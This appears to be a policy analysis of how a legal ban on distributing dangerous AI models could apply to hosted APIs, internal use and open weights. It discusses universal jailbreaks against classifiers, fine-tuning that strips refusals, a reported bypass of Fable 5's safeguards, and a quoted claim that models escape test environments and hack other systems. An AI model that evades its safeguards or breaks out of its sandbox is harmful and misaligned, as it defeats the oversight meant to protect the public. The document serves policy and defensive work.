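In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, that controlled exports of model weights for the first time. A company would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, though many companies in the United States and allied countries would have been exempt. The rule did not apply to published weights, however large the model. It also left out closed models less powerful than the most powerful open one, which makes sense if the aim is to prevent only risk beyond what open models already pose. Foreign customers could still have used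 a hosted model through an API, because the rule controlled the movement of weights.

Under the rule, a company could have published a file to the whole world without a licence, even though it might have needed one to send the same file to a single engineer abroad. The department said that, for now, the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, it announced that it would rescind the rule.

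The exemption for published material suits a law meant to keep secrets from foreign rivals, since published weights are no longer secret. The same exemption would defeat the purpose of the ban, because a developer that expected a damaging finding could publish the weights and be exempt from then on.

### Releasing a model and deploying it

AI developer Jeremy Howard objects to a single definition of distribution. His *What policy makers need to know about AI* separates releasing a model's weights from deploying a system that runs them. Meta released Llama 3 by publishing its weights. OpenAI deploys its models through ChatGPT and an API, and other companies deploy products built on that API without receiving the weights.

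Howard wants the law to regulate deployment, including deployment inside a company, but not release. A model's weights are a list of numbers, and the code that runs Llama 3 is fewer than 300 lines of arithmetic. Neither can hurt anyone until somebody connects the model to the world, for example by letting it write messages that trick people into revealing passwords. A deployed system can also have monitoring and human oversight, which can't be built into the weights alone.

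Howard was responding to California's SB 1047, which at the time used "deploy" and "release" without defining either. He argued that if developers had to show that a large model was safe before releasing it, nobody could release one openly, because anyone can change its behaviour afterwards. His example was Qwen 2 72B, a Chinese model that described Taiwan as an inseparable part of China. Other developers fine-tuned it for about 0.03% of the original training time, and the new version called Taiwan a sovereign state whose status is disputed. Howard later learned from the California legislature's privacy committee that the bill's definition of AI was originally meant for systems, as he recommended, and that its use for models was an error.

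This argument is much weaker against the ban than it was against SB 1047, because under the ban a developer doesn't have to prove anything before release. Howard's alternative would also fail against the worst dangers. He accepts that another developer can always remove the safeguards from open software. If it is legal to publish the weights of a model that can help make a weapon, the authorities have to find every criminal who runs a copy. Stored weights harm nobody until someone runs them, but the same is true of a computer virus on a disk.

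The distinction between release and deployment is still useful. A law that treats them as one act can't easily require testers to examine a hosted model with its safeguards and a downloadable one without them. It may also be unable to match the remedy to the danger. If Heron's safeguards hold up well, for example, banning publication of its weights while leaving the API open might be enough.

Defining distribution to include both API access and release of the model does little harm if the law lets officials treat them separately later. The FRONTIER Act uses "deploy" for both, but lets the Commerce Secretary limit an order to particular channels of access. A ban that covered both without this option would force officials to either close a safe API or allow a dangerous release.

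### Seven hard cases

Suppose testers have shown Heron to be dangerous and the law now bans anyone from distributing it. The table shows whether each act would probably count as distributing Heron if the law borrowed its definition from one of these texts. It uses the AI Act's definition of "making available" and New York's June 2025 definition of "deploy".

| Act | Ball's draft | EU AI Act | New York, June 2025 | July FRONTIER Act |
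|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cloud company offers Heron to its customers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone offers a fine-tuned Heron | Unclear, because it counts as a new developer's model | Probably, if the changes are small | Unclear | Yes |
| Someone offers a compressed Heron | Unclear | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Someone offers a model trained on Heron's outputs | No | No | No, but it may be covered in its own right | Yes, if it was made after the order and relies substantially on them |
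| A thief takes the weights from the developer | Not by the developer | Not by the developer | Probably not by the developer | Not by the developer |
| A researcher sends an outside colleague a copy | Probably | No, unless it is commercial | Yes, unless it is for evaluation or development | Yes, unless it is for evaluation or development |
| A website links to a download elsewhere | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |

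Cloud hosting is the easiest case, because the cloud company lets outsiders use the model. It is less clear who has to stop. New York's prohibition applied only to large developers, so a host that had never trained a large model could have continued. The FRONTIER Act doesn't name hosts, but an order binds anyone who knows about it and acts with the developer. That would normally include a cloud company that sells Heron under a contract with its developer.

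Compression makes a model smaller and cheaper to run, either by storing each weight less precisely (quantization) or by removing weights that matter little (pruning). The compressed model may differ from the original in every number and still be almost as good at hacking. Under Ball's draft, a person who "substantially modifies" a model's weights becomes the developer of the result, so someone who compressed Heron could claim to have made a new model that no tester has examined. The FRONTIER Act prevents this by naming quantization, pruning, fine-tuning and merging with another model.

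The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that someone who modifies a general-purpose model, for example by fine-tuning it, becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. This threshold works reasonably well for deciding who has to write the documentation, but it is a bad test for the ban because a very small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. A better rule would treat every modified copy of a banned model as banned until testers show that the danger is gone.

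Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, should have a different default. The ban should require a separate finding for each distilled model, because the new model has its own weights and may have learned only part of what the original could do. Testers can check whether it has the dangerous ability. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order covers any model that anyone trains in substantial part on the banned model's outputs after the order takes effect. That could include a small algebra tutor trained on Heron's explanations, even though the tutor can't hack anything. It would leave out a model that a rival finished training on Heron's hacking attempts the day before the order took effect, unless the Secretary named that model as well.

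An order under the FRONTIER Act can cover a model without binding everyone who distributes it. It binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and those who knowingly act with them. Suppose a stranger downloaded Heron in March, fine-tuned it alone and put it online in June. The order would cover that model but wouldn't bind the stranger. The ban avoids this gap by making distribution illegal for everyone, though enforcing it would still require finding the stranger.

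A developer whose model weights are stolen has not distributed them, since it gave nobody access. The FRONTIER Act and Ball's draft both list unauthorised copying of weights among the incidents that developers must be ready to handle, and the FRONTIER Act also requires developers to report it. New York's word "foreseeably" might have made a company responsible for distribution if it ignored clear warnings about its security. A thief who offers the weights to others is distributing them under any ordinary meaning of the word. The law should say so, so that websites can't keep a stolen copy online on the grounds that the developer never released it.

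The exception for evaluation should protect a researcher who gives a colleague a copy so they can repeat a test, but not one who gives it to a colleague who wants a free coding assistant. The AI Act is more lenient because it covers only commercial supply. That limit would be dangerous in a ban, since hobbyists can spread a file as widely as a company can.

A link points to a copy that somebody else provides, so a law against making a model available probably doesn't cover linking. A law with broader wording could. In 2001 a US appeals court upheld an order against a website that had linked to a program for unlocking DVDs, under a statute that forbids people to "traffic" in such tools. A legislature that wants to ban links should limit the ban to people who know that the model is illegal and mean to help others get it. Otherwise a reporter could break the law by linking to a source in a story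 about Heron.

Under the January 2025 export rule, most of these cases would have depended on whether private weights crossed a border. Running Heron in a foreign data centre could have required a licence if Heron was above the size threshold and no exemption applied. Sending a colleague abroad a compressed copy, or a fine-tuned copy whose weights were still private, could have required one under the same conditions. A thief who sent stolen weights abroad would have had no licence. A distilled model would have needed a licence only if it met the threshold itself. Linking to weights the developer had already published would have been legal.

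### Use inside the company

Even after the ban applies to Heron, its developer can keep using it to write software, search for security flaws and train a successor. Keeping Heron inside the company removes most of the risk if the danger is that it helps criminals, but may hardly reduce the risk if the danger is that it escapes human control.

When Sara Jacobs presented the outline of the SAFE AI Act in November, she complained that AI companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", according to her office. A ban on distribution would not prevent that kind of accident, because it can happen during a test, before any customer has access to the model.

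The line between internal use and distribution also needs care. Suppose Heron's developer sells security reports that its staff produce with the model. The customers get no access to Heron, so this is probably not deployment under the FRONTIER Act. But if customers can order any analysis they like and the staff just pass on the results, the service works like an API. The AI Act's introductory text has a useful limit, under which a company's use of its own model counts as internal only if that use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights.

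Several proposals cover internal use directly, but they give officials very different powers. Ball's draft requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage dangers from their own use of their models. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have required both published plans that cover decisions about internal use and a confidential way to report catastrophic risks from that use. Neither draft lets an official stop a company from using a dangerous model internally.

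The July FRONTIER Act would stop a company's internal use of a model on the same evidence of imminent catastrophic risk that would justify stopping its sale. The SAFE AI Act's tests would come earlier, before any internal use. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, would not apply to a company that never released its model.

Federal preemption could also make it harder for a state to cover internal use. The Great American AI Act draft would have blocked, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, while allowing laws on how companies distribute, offer or use AI products. The Future of Privacy Forum warned that many state laws don't fit neatly into either category. A state ban on distributing dangerous models would probably have survived, but a rule against using such a model to train its successor would have looked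 much more like regulation of development.

If the ban also covered internal use, testers would need access to models that customers can't use. The FRONTIER Act's private verifiers would have some of that access, because the largest developers would have to show them unredacted records at any time. Uninvited testers would have none, so nobody outside the company could start the process that leads to a ban.

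A complete stop could also prevent the developer from fixing the model. Its engineers need to run Heron to reproduce the finding, try new safeguards and check that a repair works. An order against internal use should therefore allow that work on isolated computers while forbidding all other internal use, as the FRONTIER Act would permit.

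## Applying the ban to models behind an API

When customers use a model through an API, other software checks their requests and may refuse them or pass them to a different model. For Anthropic's Fable models, much of this is handled by classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and answers.

This arrangement confused people who tried to measure Fable 5 after its release in June 2026. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* explains that in Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answered flagged requests instead. Anthropic's programming tool recorded the switch in a separate log, so testers who didn't search the logs could mistake Opus 4.8's work for Fable 5's. If a law only required testers to examine "the model", they wouldn't know whether to test Fable 5 alone or everything a customer gets.

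### The model alone or the whole service

Suppose Heron's developer had offered the model only through an API. If the law requires testers to examine the model alone, they test a version without safeguards, and the developer has to close the API once they show that this version can break into networks. This is the simpler rule because the result stays valid when the developer adjusts a filter, and nobody has to argue about how hard the filter is to get past.

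But the rule would also ban products whose safeguards work. Fable 5.2 would become illegal along with Mythos 5.2, the less restricted form of the same model, although Fable's safeguards barely affect many kinds of work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a test of scientific research. Developers would also have less reason to pay for good safeguards, since these would no longer keep a product legal.

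If testers examine the whole service instead, Heron stays legal as long as its safeguards hold. But determined experts can usually get past them. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that defeats its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of harmful requests. Britain's AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. If a single jailbreak were enough to prove danger, a ban based on testing the whole service would cover almost the same products as one based on testing the model alone.

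The law therefore needs a measure of how serious a jailbreak is. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic published a draft of a scale it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Assessors score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the level if the total seems to understate the danger, but can't lower it.

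A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets level 0, whatever its other scores. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that led a model to discover the software flaw Log4Shell in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. That rating is reasonable for a flaw everyone knows about. However, the scale also counts other companies' AI models as existing tools, so a legislature that borrowed it would need a fixed baseline for those models.

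A sensible law would use both tests in order. Testers would examine the model alone first, and consider its safeguards only if they found a danger. The provider could then keep the service open only by showing outside testers that its safeguards reduce the danger enough. This shifts part of the burden of proof to the provider, but only after someone else has proved the underlying model dangerous. The first test would also determine whether the developer may publish the weights, since users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded copy.

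### How well safeguards resist determined users

The best safeguards improved quickly in 2025. The British institute compared two leading systems released six months apart by timing how long an expert took to jailbreak each one into answering questions about biological misuse. The expert needed 10 minutes for the first, using a weakness that was already public, and more than seven hours for the second, which required a new technique. The institute's universal jailbreaks still generally produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

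Defences against jailbreaks improved much more slowly outside biology. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gave typical jailbreak times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Simple, widely known techniques still worked on some recent systems. More capable models were not noticeably harder to jailbreak, so the differences came mostly from how much effort companies put into their defences.

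Safeguards against hacking had become stronger by the spring of 2026, but testers could still defeat them. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the institute's team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Fable 5 seems to have held up better. Anthropic, the US and British governments and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards before its release, and by the end of June nobody had found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic. But people can disagree about whether a jailbreak has happened. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model soon after its launch, and that Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak.

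Seven hours of an expert's time is little for a criminal group planning a major attack. The British institute expects that a beginner would need far longer, but a beginner can copy the technique if an expert posts it online. The provider then has to notice and fix the problem before many people use the technique, so the speed of the fix matters as much as the strength of the original safeguard. A provider can make that fix for everyone at once, which is the best reason to let safeguards count in favour of an API.

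### The withdrawal of Fable 5

The closest the United States has come to banning a model behind an API lasted 18 days. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers then reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards that got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. On 12 June the government used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

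In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It argued that treating every narrow jailbreak this way "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the British results support the point. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) left open whether the order was wise, but objected that the company had no due process and that the government had relied on powers designed for other purposes.

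Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how service resumed. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The US testing centre CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks.

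The new classifier may have done little for security, and it blocks more harmless programming requests than before. It passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had said could find the same flaws and write the same exploit code. A second tester might have revealed this before the shutdown if one had been required to confirm the finding and compare Fable 5 with older models.

### What a provider can do after a finding

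Withdrawing the model is the surest response, but it also disrupts customers the most, because every product built on the model stops working. It makes most sense when the danger doesn't depend on what users ask. For example, if a model might escape human control while doing ordinary office work, blocking questions about hacking won't help much.

A provider can instead return customers to an earlier version. This keeps most of the customers' products running, but it helps only if the earlier version lacks the dangerous ability. When developers release new models every few months, the previous one may be nearly as dangerous. Testers should therefore examine the earlier version too, if they haven't already.

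Blocking a whole subject is quick and leaves the model available for other subjects. Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because developing a more precise filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. People who asked about symptoms or laboratory results could get an answer from a weaker model instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) reported that a new filter had cut switches to the weaker model by about 85% in tests. This relative figure doesn't show how many harmless questions the filter still catches.

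After the update, Fable 5 still would not help with virology, toxicology or designing molecules, so professional biologists and drug developers couldn't use it for their research. Anthropic acknowledged that legitimate medicine can look dangerous. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic parts of snake venom.

A narrower filter disrupts legitimate users less, but it takes longer to build and gives attackers more room to disguise their requests. Providers usually make filters broad enough to catch slightly disguised attacks, even though this also catches some requests that are probably harmless.

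The provider can also offer the capability through a limited product. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a service in which customers choose some of their own code for Mythos 5 to scan. They get back a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but no general access to the model. This suits defensive tasks that a company can define in advance, though it wouldn't help a biologist who needs to ask unexpected questions.

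Before service resumes, outside testers should repeat the original attack and try variations on it. A high blocking rate alone is not enough. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once:

*1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63*

The provider may close the account after a few suspicious requests, and an answer that gets through may be too vague to help with an attack. Anthropic says that is true of the few cases its June classifier misses. Testers should therefore measure how many attempts a user can make before the provider steps in, and whether any successful answer would help an attacker. They should do some of this from ordinary customer accounts, in case the provider gives known testers a stricter version.

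If the provider switches to an earlier version or blocks a whole subject, it should not have to wait for a long study of the dangerous model. Testers only need to confirm that customers can no longer get the dangerous help.

### Access for vetted users

The last option is to offer the capability only to customers the provider has checked. If the law counts this as distribution, the ban needs an explicit exception for it.

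In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, the first model in the series, only to nearly 50 partners in Project Glasswing, a programme meant to help defenders find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. It later invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic had first said no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release, and then released Fable 5 less than three months later. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners in June, after the US government asked it to.

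Since October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three levels of access for security work.

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised mock attacks and writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, though reviews were taking longer |
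| Specialized Access | Authorised mock attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals must show government ID and may have to take a live photograph of themselves. Organisations that want to carry out mock attacks also need background checks and strong protection against stolen accounts. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the highest level. Approval normally covers only work on an organisation's own systems, so a security firm needs separate permission to serve clients. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to watch for misuse.

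Biologists have had similar programmes. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions more detailed answers on sensitive subjects but still blocks help with weapons. OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". Anthropic was enrolling the first participants in a life sciences programme in August, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*. Verified organisations can now apply to use Mythos 5.2 for biology.

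Checking identity is only a first step, because an approved user can turn to crime or have a password stolen. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes a system for biology, modelled on banks' checks against money laundering. Universities and other institutions would vouch for their researchers, and the provider would screen the model's answers and watch for suspicious patterns over time. The provider would need the identity check to trace suspicious activity to a person, and the monitoring to catch a verified researcher who gradually began to misuse the model. But researchers outside institutions would have nobody to vouch for them.

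Vetting can also leave out legitimate users for mundane reasons. In *Cyber blocks*, a discussion on the forum of the programming tool Cursor, a developer of security software wrote that Opus 4.8 blocked most prompts. Anthropic told the developer to apply through Cursor, which didn't yet have a way to apply. Anthropic's programme now allows applications through other companies' platforms. This is one case, and there are no good public figures on how much useful work such restrictions prevent.

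If vetted access became the only legal way to use a dangerous model, providers would have great power over their customers. Anthropic, for example, can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A law should require providers to publish the criteria for access, give reasons for refusing it, and allow an appeal to someone outside the company. Otherwise a provider could use safety as a pretext to cut off a competitor or an unwelcome tester.

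### Changes after the test

A provider can change a hosted model at any time without customers noticing. It may retrain the model, loosen a filter or connect the model to new tools while keeping the same name. It can also improve the software around the model. The British institute spent two weeks doing this and raised one leading model's score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points.

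Some safeguards are also hard to detect. The documentation released with Fable 5 described measures to limit its help with developing competing AI models (quoted in Willison, 2026). These would weaken the model's answers without notifying the user, and Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. An outside tester measuring whether Fable 5 could speed up AI research might have recorded a low score without any sign that the safeguards had caused it.

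Retesting at set intervals would catch changes that nobody had noticed or reported, but a provider could release new versions between tests. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 in November, so a test six months after the first release would have come after the release of two successors. A provider that knows the test date could also tighten its filters just for the test. Regular tests also need a consequence for failing. Bullock pointed out that the June draft of the Great American AI Act required regular outside audits but didn't make clear what would happen if an auditor found a company's protections inadequate.

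Retesting after every material change would catch problems sooner, but the provider shouldn't decide alone which changes are material. The law could list them: new weights, a looser filter, new tools, or access for a new group of users. In an emergency, a provider should be able to tighten a filter at once and have it tested afterwards. Because filters change often, testers could run a short automatic check after each change and do a full test only if the results shifted. They would have to replace the test questions regularly, since the provider can see every request.

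Of the reasons to retest a model, complaints require the least work from testers, because the person complaining may already have the evidence. The action against Fable 5 began with a report from Amazon's researchers, and Anthropic has since invited researchers to submit jailbreaks for review. But criminals who find a jailbreak have a strong reason not to report it. To screen out weak complaints, testers should reproduce the reported problem before starting a full investigation.

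Retesting should be compulsory only for services that stay open because of their safeguards even though testers found the underlying model dangerous. Three kinds of test would cover most of the gaps: a short check after each listed change, a full test after a credible complaint, and an unannounced full test at least once a year. The provider should also keep copies of old filters and a dated record of its changes, so that if a jailbreak appears in March, testers can find out whether it already worked when the service passed in January.

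## Applying the ban to open weights

A company that offers a dangerous model through an API may be able to keep selling it if its safeguards work well. A company that publishes the weights cannot rely on safeguards, because users can remove them. The same finding might therefore require one developer to spend a few weeks on a filter and another to stop distributing its model altogether.

### What changes when the weights are public

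The developer of an open model can't recall the copies that people have already downloaded, and a legal order can remove only the copies that somebody finds. Showing that a model is dangerous after its release therefore does much less good if the weights are open than if the model is offered only through an API.

Safeguards don't last either. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, an explainer for policymakers, points out that people don't have to remove a model's refusals themselves, because others have already posted versions without them. Some models refuse little to begin with. NIST reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to write exploits or attack a mock network. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model, and *Beyond the Binary* cites research in which standard tests often missed the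 change.

Finally, nobody monitors how people use a downloaded model. An API provider can notice that an account has asked forty suspicious questions in a week and close the account, but someone who runs the model on their own machine can keep asking them.

Running a large model also takes powerful hardware, though. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at one byte per weight, that takes 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than a laptop has. A criminal who needs a few answers about a weapon could rent enough computers for a short time, but one who wants to attack thousands of companies at once would have to pay a lot. Open weights therefore probably add more danger in biology, where a little advice may help a lot, than in large-scale hacking.

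### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Since users can retrain an open model, testers should measure what it can do after somebody has retrained it to cause harm. OpenAI did this before it published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, using its own staff to do the harmful retraining. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment.

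The researchers imagined a skilled group that could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train an equally good model from scratch. They first produced a version that almost never refused requests and was otherwise about as able as before. They then trained the model further to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking.

They compared the results with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" level of danger. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives beginners meaningful help in creating known threats.

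On a set of biology questions about the stages of making a weapon, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the expert baseline of about 20%. A tester who examined only the released version would have learned nothing about the model's knowledge. However, even the retrained version did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

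The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the retrained model scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

Retraining made little difference to hacking ability. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and remained below o3's. In five simulated networks, every model failed every time unless it got hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a copy of some software for flaws, but would risk discovery on a live system.

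OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models but would not substantially advance them, which contributed to its decision to release the weights. The test supports that decision reasonably well for August 2025. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open models, so if anything they overstated how much gpt-oss added. But they used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so a determined attacker might have got more out of the model. The hacking results are now badly out of date. By July 2026, Kimi K3 could complete an attack on a different simulated network from start to finish in one of ten attempts, without retraining.

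### How hard should testers try?

OpenAI was testing its own product and had an interest in the answer. Outside testers would be more independent, but few can spend millions of dollars on computing or have training methods as good as OpenAI's. They would tend to underestimate what an attacker could do, and an underestimate would leave the model legal under the ban. A legislature that wants the ban to work for open weights therefore has to pay for expensive tests.

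The ban also has to limit the resources testers can use. With enough money, a tester could turn almost any model into a dangerous one, and the result would reflect the tester's work more than the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that evaluators describe the attacker before they start, under six headings that include skill, money and time. The ban could apply this idea by fixing a budget in advance, for example 1% of what the model cost to train. For a model that cost $200 million, testers could spend up to $2 million, which is close to what OpenAI assumed.

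A successful test also creates a dangerous model. OpenAI did not publish its retrained versions, and the law should require testers to store theirs as securely as a developer stores its most valuable weights.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A model that refuses dangerous requests still has the knowledge to answer them, which is why users can undo the refusals so easily. A developer could instead try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. If this worked, an open model could pass even a hostile test.

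OpenAI tried a mild form of data filtering with gpt-oss, roughly halving the text from several biology collections in its training data. This seems to have achieved very little. With refusals trained out of both models, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had trained on the full amount.

A much stricter attempt gave better results. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove anything that looked relevant to biological weapons. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the models trained on filtered text did as well as the others on general tests.

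The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with harmless questions on related biology. When the filtered models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) of relevant science. The filtered models still knew much less than the unfiltered one. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

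But the filtered models could still use information that a user supplied, such as by answering questions about a scientific abstract in the prompt. A second safeguard, which disrupts how a model processes dangerous topics, largely prevented this. No combination of safeguards stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can already find the right text may not gain much from the model.

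They also acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips. Good training material may be a bigger obstacle, since the research collection they used cost more than $200,000 to make, including its companion datasets and tests. Their models had only 6.9 billion weights and were weaker than other open models of that size. A model hundreds of times larger might infer some of the missing facts from ordinary biology.

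Moonshot tried the same approach to limit hacking ability in a model of that larger size. According to Maier, the company noticed that Kimi K3.1 Pro got better at exploiting software flaws as training went on. It traced the improvement to security material in the training text and security exercises in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

Moonshot then tested the model on real, recently published flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use. The model had three attempts to take control of each program. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model, K3, had solved 33.3%.

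Removing the data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but erased only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The model scored 81% as released, but a hostile tester would first try to train the missing skill back in. The 90.5% score of the version with the data suggests how high the score could then go.

The two results are compatible if filtering works better on facts than on skills. A model can't easily guess a fact that appears in only a few documents once those are filtered out, but it can learn most of what it needs for hacking from ordinary programming. Other experiments also fit this explanation. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering did not reliably stop models from producing abusive text, which takes no special knowledge.

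Under the ban, removal would matter if it brought a model below the limit. If the law set the limit at 85% on Moonshot's test, the cuts would have made K3.1 Pro legal, at least before any retraining. If the limit were 60%, the model would have been banned with or without the cuts, and Moonshot would have had little reason to make them.

### Passing at release and failing later

An open model can become dangerous without anyone changing its original weights. People can write better software to run it, find better ways to fine-tune it, or combine it with a stronger model. Meta published the weights of Llama 3 405B in July 2024. By February 2025, about 1,000 worked examples were enough to teach an ordinary model to reason through a problem at length before answering, and anyone who had kept a copy of Llama could try this on it.

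Suppose that an open model scores 40 on a hacking test at its release, and that the law bans any model that reaches 60. Tools improve enough to add ten points every six months:

*time to reach the limit = 6 months × (60 − 40) ÷ 10 = 12 months*

The model passes testing in January, scores 50 in July and reaches 60 the following January. By then, thousands of people may have copies. The assumed ten-point gain is plausible, since the British institute once raised a leading model's score by nearly that much in two weeks by improving the software around it.

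A legislature could respond in three ways.

| Rule | What happens to the model in the example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A safety margin of 25 points for open weights | It scores above the lower limit of 35, so the developer may not publish the weights | It bans models that nobody has shown to be dangerous |
| Six months behind an API before the weights come out | The developer publishes at a score of 50, and the model reaches the limit six months later | It delays every harmless model too |
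| A ban on new copies only | Downloads are legal for a year and then stop | People who already have the model keep it |

The size of the margin depends on how fast tools improve, which nobody can predict well. In the example, a 20-point margin lasts a year, but it would last only six months if tools improved twice as fast. A margin also changes what testers have to show, from a model being dangerous to only that it might become dangerous.

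Staged release works better against unexpected dangers. Millions of users try things that testers never thought of, and if one of them finds a danger while the model is still available only through an API, the developer can withdraw the model. But a delay helps against gradual improvement only if it lasts long enough, which in the example means a full year.

Once a model is public, the ordinary rule amounts to a ban on new copies. This keeps the model from spreading further and stops companies from building new services on it. But criminals who saved a copy can keep using it after law-abiding users lose access, so this is the weakest of the three options if used alone.

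A better rule would require staged release only for models that score close to the limit. Developers could release the weights of a model that scores 10 immediately, but they would have to offer one that scores 50 through an API for some months first. This compromises the principle that untested models are legal, because someone has to test a model to know whether it is close to the limit. But the rule would affect few developers, and it would apply only to releases that can't be undone.

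### How far open models trail closed ones

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 paper from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had stayed about the same. K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, though neither model completed the hardest one. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to approved organisations in June, and K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November, so anyone could download a model about as good at these attacks about five months later.

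Other estimates of the lag vary widely. The explainer for policymakers puts the average at roughly three months. UK AISI's broader report on AI trends used outside data and gave four to eight months. Zhang cites an estimate of six months to a year from the research group Epoch AI, and *Beyond the Binary* cites an older Epoch AI estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

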